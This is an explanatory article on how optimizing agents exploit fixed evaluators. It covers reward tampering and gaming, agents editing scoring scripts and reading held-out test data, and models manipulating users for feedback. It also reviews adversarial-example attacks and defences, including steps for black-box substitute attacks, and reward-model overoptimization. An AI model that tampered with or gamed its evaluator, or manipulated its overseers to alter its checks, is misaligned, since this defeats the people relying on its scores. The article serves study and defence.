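# Fixed evaluators as optimization targets: whether an improving agent finds and exploits the errors of a checker that does not change

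## What is a fixed evaluator, and what does locking it protect against?

In machine learning, an evaluator is any procedure that scores, accepts or rejects what an AI system produces. The evaluators in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, include proof checkers, test suites, reward models (neural networks that learn to predict how good an output is), language models that act as judges, written rubrics and human raters. A fixed evaluator is one whose behaviour stays the same while the system it evaluates keeps improving. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all of the papers they surveyed study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and very few study open-ended improvement, in which a system also changes the criteria that define improvement.

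Designers often also lock the evaluator by putting its code and data where the system cannot change them. This prevents the system from raising its score by rewriting the program that computes it. The system may still raise its score by finding outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and a fixed evaluator will keep accepting them.

Suppose a developer wants a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. A language model writes candidate functions, and a test file runs each one on the years 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The model is the *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses its outputs or actions, and the test file is the evaluator. The developer's *true objective* is a function that gives the right answer for every year in the Gregorian calendar. The *proxy score* is the number of tests passed, which only partly measures that objective.

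A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four scores four out of four, but it wrongly calls 1900 a leap year. A function that stores the four expected answers and returns "no" for every other year also gets full marks. Each of these is an *accepted error*, a single output that passes the evaluator but fails the true objective. A *blind spot* is a set of such outputs, here all the functions that get those four years right and some other year wrong.

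How much a blind spot matters depends on *optimization pressure*, the amount of search applied against the evaluator. Researchers measure it by the number of candidates tried, queries or training steps, or by how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If a competent model writes one leap-year function and stops, it will probably write the full rule, in which case the gap in the tests does no harm. If correct solutions to a task are rare and the model makes ten thousand attempts, a solution that passes is much more likely to be a wrong one that the tests miss.

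### Reward, filter and gate

Developers put evaluators to use in three ways, and the route by which the verdict gets back to the policy differs among them.

In training, the evaluator can supply the reward. The policy writes a function, the test file returns a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. An incorrect function that the tests accept gets the same score as a correct one, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. The next round of search starts from the updated weights, which retain whatever the policy has learned.

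A filter selects among a policy's outputs without changing its weights. In the common version, best-of-n, the policy draws n outputs and the developer keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. The policy never receives the score, but the user receives only the selected output, so the optimization pressure acts on the policy and filter together, and it grows with n. A filter becomes a reward once developers train a model on the outputs it selected. Chen and colleagues point out that one scoring signal can rank candidates while a system is in use or fine-tune the policy afterwards, and that several systems do both.

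A gate checks a policy's actions at run time, before they take effect. For example, when a coding agent proposes to delete a directory, the gate allows or blocks the command. A gate exerts pressure on the policy only if its verdicts influence the policy. If they don't, the gate will still make mistakes, but nothing steers the policy towards them, and the error rate should stay the same as long as the policy and its tasks do.

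That isolation is easy to lose. The agent may see the refusal and try another command. Developers may train the next version on logs in which blocked actions ended in failure. Or they may leave the gate running in the training environment, so the agent earns the task reward only if the gate allows its actions. Training then favours actions that pass the gate, even though nobody meant the gate to be a reward.

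### Why designers lock evaluators

Computer security has an older version of the same design. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His panel was most concerned that a legitimate user could write a program to modify the operating system and switch off its controls. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of permitted kinds of access.

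Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if an attacker can alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

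He then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against this list. Most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The panel also rejected test attacks as a substitute for analysis. A team of attackers can reveal flaws, but if it fails to break in, the system's security remains unknown. The three requirements appear almost word for word in the US government's current catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*.

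A locked evaluator can be tamper-proof, and a gate can check every action, but complete verification is harder to achieve. A reference monitor looks up permissions that an outside authority has already decided, so engineers can in principle verify that each lookup is correct. An evaluator of code or essays has to estimate whether something is good, usually without a list of right answers to consult. A large reward model is also not small in Anderson's sense. The leap-year test file is small, and its author could prove that it runs exactly as written, but it would still pass the divide-by-four function.

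The other motive for locking is the concern that a self-improving system able to rewrite its own code might also rewrite its goals. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, proposed a "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture" to address this problem. Developers could wrap the design around many different artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and it includes a narrower AI component that estimates probabilities. He argued informally that such a system may be able to preserve its initial goals while radically improving its general intelligence. He aimed for a system that would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

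Making part of a system immutable is a blunter way to pursue the same aim, and Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, does not expect it to work for AI at the human level or beyond. He thinks a system with some immutable parts and some highly adaptable ones will often adjust the adaptable parts to get around the limits. It could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AI systems to change the supposedly immutable parts. He presents this as a strong feeling, with reasons but no experiment to support it. A better lock would help keep people or other AI systems from changing the locked parts, but it would not stop the system from working around them.

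### Tampering and gaming

Tampering means changing the evaluator, its data or its verdict, while gaming means submitting outputs that an intact evaluator misjudges. An agent that edits the leap-year test file so that every function passes is tampering, and an agent that submits the divide-by-four function is gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction between reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecification in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

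An agent can tamper with its evaluator without breaking into the code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes cases where an agent influences how its developers train or update the reward function. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design its own update and replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Locking an evaluator therefore also requires securing the update channel and deciding who may use it.

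Not every paper uses the terms this way. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of "specification gaming", a broad term for earning high reward without completing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. An agent that exploits a simulator glitch without changing the scoring code is gaming in the narrower sense.

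Human evaluators are the hardest to classify as fixed or altered. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving favourable feedback without serving them any better. The model could be said to have altered the user, which would be tampering, or to have fooled a user who stayed the same. The paper calls this behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in what the user wants, though it acknowledges that the mathematics allows either description.

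Tampering and gaming need different remedies. Access controls can stop tampering with whatever they cover. Gaming calls for an evaluator with fewer blind spots, or ones that are harder for the agent to reach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that improving the reward model would solve gaming in principle, but that whether this can succeed in practice is "arguably one of the biggest open questions" for the approach.

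### What happened when researchers locked an evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents tamper when nothing prevents it. They gave language-model agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small images, and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each agent edited files in a folder that contained both the training script and the script that computed the final score. Its prompt told it to improve the score and did not suggest touching the evaluation. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and each model ran 240 episodes under each set of access rules.

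When the rules allowed agents to alter the evaluation, they did so in about half of the episodes, and reported scores rose well above the true ones. Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by using a clean copy of the scoring script, kept outside the agent's folder, to compute the score that counted. Their abstract describes the tampering attempts as "eliminated", but an agent can still edit the copy in its folder. The design guarantees only that such edits can't change the score that counts. The lock increased median running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent because it required extra checks and scoring runs. For control agents that changed nothing in the folder, the strictest rules added only about 2 percent.

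The figure of one half needs some care because any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whether purposeful or clumsy. The experiment also divided its episodes evenly between two agent designs, so the reported rate of 0.5 for each model would also result if one design always edited the script and the other never did. Both models are also very weak by current standards, so the rate is a poor guide to what a capable agent would do.

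A scripted attacker in the same study gives better evidence of what locking the evaluator fails to prevent. It tried both to rewrite the evaluator and to read the held-out test data during training. When only the evaluator was locked, the attacker succeeded in reading the test data in all 120 episodes for each model. A classifier trained on the test answers can earn a high score from an evaluator that works as designed, so this attack is closer to gaming the evaluator than to tampering with it. Atinafu and Cohen stopped it with a separate rule that denied access to the test files during training. Together, the lock and this rule blocked every scripted attack.

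That second measure worked because the shortcut required a file that the agent did not need for its task. It would not stop the divide-by-four function, which requires no forbidden file. Atinafu and Cohen did not measure whether agents exploit an intact metric through ordinary submissions, and they did not train a policy against the locked score, so their result does not show how gaming grows as optimization pressure rises.

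### How a one percent error rate becomes nine percent

An evaluator can have a low overall error rate even when a much larger share of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. The evaluator accepts all 100 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, and rejects the remaining 890. It has misjudged 10 of the 1,000 outputs, or 1 percent. But 10 of the 110 outputs it accepted are wrong, so a user who sees only accepted outputs gets an error rate of 9.1 percent.

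The gap widens as the task gets harder. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, and the evaluator lets wrong outputs through at the same rate as before, 10 in every 900. It then accepts the 10 correct outputs and 11 of the 990 wrong ones. More than half of the accepted outputs are now wrong, although the evaluator still errs on only about 1 percent of all outputs. Better engineering can lower the error rate, but in some settings a gate provably must err.

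The cases so far involve no search for the evaluator's errors. We can add that pressure to the first case by letting the evaluator give graded scores, with the 10 accepted errors scoring above every correct output. A single random draw from the policy is an accepted error 1 percent of the time. Best-of-10 sampling returns one about 10 percent of the time, and best-of-100 about 63 percent, while the average proxy score of the selected output rises with the number of draws. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

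The outcome depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. If the same 10 errors scored below every correct output, best-of-100 would return a correct output almost every time, and more search would improve the results. The average proxy score rises in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart. That requires an *audit*, an independent and more laborious check of whether the accepted outputs meet the true objective.

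## How does a search find the errors of a trained classifier?

Best-of-n sampling finds an evaluator's errors by drawing outputs until a high-scoring error turns up by chance. If the evaluator is a neural network, a search can be much faster, because anyone with the network's weights can calculate how to change an output to raise its score. Much of the research on this kind of search uses image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a set of categories.

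Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network they studied and every image they tried, this method found an altered image that the network misclassified and that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs *adversarial examples* and the regions that contain them "blind spots".

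### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score with respect to an image gives, for each pixel, how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Developers train a network by calculating a similar gradient for its weights and using it to adjust them. An attacker adjusts the pixels instead. As long as the classifier stays fixed, each step of the search builds on the last.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

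η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and J the loss that training minimizes, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. Adding η to x gives the adversarial example.

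They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.25. A neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A much simpler model that distinguishes 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on the original digits and 99 percent on the altered ones. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

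A linear classifier shows why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose it takes an image of 10,000 pixel values, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.01. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change adds 0.0005 to the score on average, so 10,000 of them add 5. If ε is the largest change allowed per pixel value, m the average absolute weight and n the number of values, the total shift is εmn. It therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

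If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 5 can raise an image's score from −2 to 3, which raises its probability of belonging to the category from 12 to 95 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is only about 0.05. An attacker could try random changes for a very long time without getting near 5.

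Real networks are not linear, so stronger attacks repeat the calculation. Projected gradient descent, the most common of these, takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

### Why test accuracy says little about these inputs

Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks that each misclassified about 2 percent of ordinary test digits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rates only to between 2.2 and 2.6 percent. When they instead searched for changes of about the same size that would fool a particular network, that network's error rate rose to 100 percent. In another test, a classifier was still right about half the time on digits so noisy that people could hardly read them.

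Test accuracy is an average over inputs that resemble the test set, and a search doesn't sample from that distribution. Suppose a classifier's errors have a combined probability of one in a billion under ordinary conditions. A test set of 10,000 images would almost certainly contain none of them, yet there could be one very close to each test image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested something like this, comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but have a total length of zero. They acknowledged that they did not know how common such inputs are.

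Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed with that account. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient sign direction, they found errors for almost any sufficiently large ε, which suggests that errors fill broad regions rather than isolated points. On either account, a developer who wants to know how an evaluator will perform under search has to measure its errors on the outputs a search produces.

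### Why the errors exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, and small changes to many inputs then add up, as in the example with 10,000 inputs. The success of a one-step attack supports this view. But the literal version of this explanation requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie in a region where the network is exactly linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually do not. The network was less linear along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. This rules out the literal version, though many small effects could still add up in a network that is only roughly linear.

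High-dimensional geometry offers an explanation that does not depend on the network. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied data spread evenly over a sphere and proved a bound relating the error rate to the average distance between a random point and the nearest error. For a given error rate, that distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap at one end of the sphere. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even that cap is near almost every point.

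On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 apart. If a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.023. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only about doubles that limit. If real images behaved this way, improving a classifier's ordinary accuracy would do little to protect it. But they may not, because they probably have much more structure than points spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a warning that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

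Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the errors come from "non-robust features", which are patterns in the data that do predict the label but that people don't notice and small changes can reverse. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would recognize it.

To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and chose a random category for each training image. They altered the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that category, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. A new network trained on it classified 63.3 percent of unaltered, correctly labelled test images correctly. Guessing would get 10 percent, and normal training gets 95.3 percent. In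 a harder version, every image of a given category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. A network trained on this version still got 43.7 percent of the test images right.

This is good evidence that at least some adversarial changes carry real information about the categories. It also fits the wider problem of proxy scores, because the classifier relies on a signal that is accurate on ordinary data, and the search changes that signal without changing what it normally indicates.

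Other researchers dispute how far the explanation holds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the same way as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds could exist. The mix matters in practice because a classifier retrained on the same data will probably learn the same non-robust features, while blind spots specific to the old weights may well disappear.

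### Attacking a classifier from the outside

An attacker doesn't always need a classifier's weights, because adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning that an input that fools one classifier tends to fool another built for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for one network fooled the other only 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for noise of that size.

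Adversarial examples also transfer between quite different kinds of model, though unevenly. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared five machine-learning techniques on the same digits. Decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no questions, were the most vulnerable. They misclassified between 47.20 and 89.29 percent of the adversarial examples, depending on which technique the examples targeted. A neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82 and 38.27 percent. A classifier that combined the votes of all five models still got up to 44.14 percent wrong.

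Non-robust features would explain this pattern, since two models trained for the same task are likely to learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on their mislabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

An attacker can exploit transfer by building a *substitute*, a copy of the target that imitates its decisions. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned a label for each image and nothing else. Their method has four steps:

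1. Collect a small set of images and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. Use the substitute's gradient to create new images in the directions where its answer changes fastest, have the target label these too, and retrain. Repeat this several times.
4. Make adversarial examples for the substitute with an ordinary gradient attack, and submit them to the target.

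The researchers trained the substitute in six rounds, starting with 150 digits from the MNIST test set. It reached only 81.20 percent accuracy, against the target's 94.97 percent, but the target misclassified 84.24 percent of the examples made with it. When they started instead with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67.00 percent accurate, but its examples still fooled the target 78.72 percent of the time. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as its gradient points in similar directions to the target's.

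In the transferability study, Papernot and colleagues used only 800 queries to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. The models then misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 percent of the adversarial examples, respectively. The researchers had trained these models themselves on simple public data, so the rates don't measure how easily an attacker could fool a guarded commercial product. But they show that an attacker can use gradients against a classifier with hidden weights if the classifier answers enough queries. People trying to get malware past a detector are in a similar position.

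### Defences that failed once the attack changed

Many researchers have proposed ways to make classifiers resist these attacks, and tested them by running existing attacks against the protected classifier. *Adaptive* attacks, which the attacker designs for a particular defence, turned out to be much more successful than existing ones.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Some passed the image through a clean-up step that had no gradient, while others changed the image at random before classifying it. The usual attacks failed against these defences, which made the classifiers look robust.

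Athalye and colleagues found ways to recover a usable direction. Where a clean-up step had no gradient, they ran it as normal to get the classifier's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This approximation is close enough to work over many search steps because a clean-up step is meant to return nearly the same image. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The defences had hidden the errors from one type of search without removing them, and the new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Without other protection, the six had accuracies between 0 and 9 percent under attack.

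By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a new defence included an adaptive test of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and got around all of them. Most were no more accurate under attack than an unprotected baseline. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had maximized a quantity that did not closely track whether the classifier was wrong. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the failed ones, though no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

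Combining defences has not helped much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that groups of weak defences offered little more protection than their individual members. When Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks, an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1 percent error rate. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that researchers have more recently found systematic weaknesses in agents built on language models that handle both text and images.

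Standardized testing has made exaggerated claims of robustness easier to catch. The usual benchmark is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, the accuracy originally claimed under attack was over 10 percentage points too high for most of them. Because AutoAttack is fixed, passing it is weaker evidence than withstanding an attacker who has studied the defence.

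### Adversarial training

The most successful practical defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. At each step, an attack alters the training images to fool the current network, and the weights are then adjusted to classify the altered images correctly. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimize the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every permitted change δ. In practice, a gradient attack approximates this maximum.

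Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut their network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The network's confidence in its remaining errors was still high, averaging 81.4 percent. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that one, a version of adversarial training, was as robust as its developers had claimed. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47 percent when attackers could change each pixel value by up to about 3 percent of its range.

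Recent results on the same dataset are not much different for networks of moderate size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several refinements of adversarial training on a common network design. Two of these, published in 2025 and 2026, classify about 86 percent of unaltered images correctly, but only 49.1 and 48.1 percent under the hardest attack in the comparison. These figures describe one network design and are not necessarily the best achieved. Still, a network that misclassifies half of the altered images is far from secure, and these networks are also less accurate on ordinary images than those given standard training, which reach about 95 percent.

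The protection also depends on how much the attacker may change the input. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of a smaller adversarially trained network fell from about 47 percent to about 11 percent as the permitted change grew. Athalye and colleagues warn that training against one type of change gives only limited protection against others. Training for longer can also reduce the protection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then drops significantly.

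### Certified bounds

All of these figures come from particular attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer.

One method uses the network's *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If the limit is small and the winning category is well ahead, no small change to the input can change the predicted category. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such limits for each of AlexNet's main layers. The product of these limits allows a change in the input to grow about 800,000 times by the output, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. Researchers now design networks to keep the constant low.

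Randomized smoothing takes a different route. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the overall set of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. *Position* (2025) gives the radius within which the answer is safe as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the share of votes for the winning category, p₂ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. If an attacker spread a change of that size evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each pixel value would move by about 3 brightness levels out of 255.

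*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these two methods as the current leaders for changes measured by straight-line distance. Guarantees of this kind weaken quickly as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change by adding up the changes to all of an image's pixel values. One of the stronger earlier smoothing methods in its comparison certifies 69.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images against a total change of 0.5, but only 29.2 percent against a total of 3. The paper's own method does better than standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast.

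*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops the Lipschitz approach, points out that smoothing also has to run the network thousands to tens of thousands of times for each image and may wrongly certify up to about 0.1 percent of cases.

A more basic limitation of both methods is that a certificate guarantees that an answer will not change for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is correct. If an evaluator wrongly accepts an output, a certificate can show that it will also accept everything close to that output. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

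### From an attacker to a policy in training

An attacker searching for an adversarial example succeeds only if the classifier gets the example wrong. A policy in training need not aim for errors, and it may raise its score by producing better outputs.

A search can find a classifier's errors even when it isn't designed to. Goodfellow and colleagues started from images of random noise and changed them to raise the score for one CIFAR-10 category. A real picture of the chosen category could also have earned a high score, but the errors were much closer to the starting point. A single step was enough to make the classifier label the noise as the chosen category 75.3 percent of the time on average, ranging from 24.7 percent for airplanes to 100 percent for frogs and trucks. A competent language model has a better starting point than noise, since many of its outputs are already good and it may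 have honest ways to improve them. The image experiments therefore don't show how often a policy will end up producing outputs that the checker wrongly scores highly.

A policy also usually receives only a score, without the evaluator's gradient. This makes the search slower, but the substitute attacks succeeded with only labels, and Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with methods that use only scores or labels than with gradients. The problem of adaptation carries over most directly. Training adapts to the current evaluator, including its defences, so a test against a fixed collection of bad outputs poorly predicts how well the evaluator will withstand training.

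Certified bounds carry over less well because they cover only small changes to a particular input, and a policy can write an entirely different essay or program.

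## How far can a policy be optimized against a learned reward model before true quality falls?

Developers who can't rely on certified bounds can measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point and check whether its answers are still improving. Researchers have done this most carefully with reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers instead of following written criteria, as a rubric judge does. In most of these experiments, true quality rises at first, then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this second stage *overoptimization*.

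### How a reward model learns to score answers

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They show people a prompt with two answers and record which answer each person prefers. The usual training method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

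Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point difference raises this to 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. A model that has learned nothing scores both answers equally, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

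The reward model can filter outputs in best-of-n sampling or supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases it has to score answers that differ more and more from those it was trained on. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain it between rounds, but experiments on overoptimization mostly keep it fixed.

### A large reward model in place of people

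To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10 percent of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

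The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from the GPT-3 family, already trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Results for single prompts are erratic, and clear trends appear only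 in averages over many prompts.

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between an optimized policy π and its starting policy π₀ to measure how far π had been optimized. This divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y sampled from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π more often produces outputs that π₀ rarely produces.

For best-of-n sampling there is a formula. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, assuming no ties. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

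KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Each tenfold increase in n eventually adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score relative to the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is the rate of early improvement and β is how quickly that rate falls with further optimization.

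The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The following figures for best-of-n are purely illustrative and use α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
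| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The true score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. A developer who draws 60,000 uses about 43 times as much computation to get a slightly worse answer, and would have done better with 100. But the decline is very gradual, and the true score would not return to zero until d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. A developer who only filters outputs is therefore more likely to waste computation than to do serious damage.

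Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. The KL divergence at which true quality peaks is very sensitive to the ratio α/β. It is about 55 when the ratio is 3 and about 148 when the ratio is 3.5, so a small error in estimating the constants could put the stopping point far from the peak.

The best-of-n law is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that its prediction held. The reinforcement-learning law can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method.

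KL divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

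### What moves the peak

A policy could be optimized further against a larger reward model before gold scores fell. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and gold scores improved. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size. Because these trends are regular, a developer could use small reward models to estimate how a larger one will perform.

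More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes on a small dataset left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

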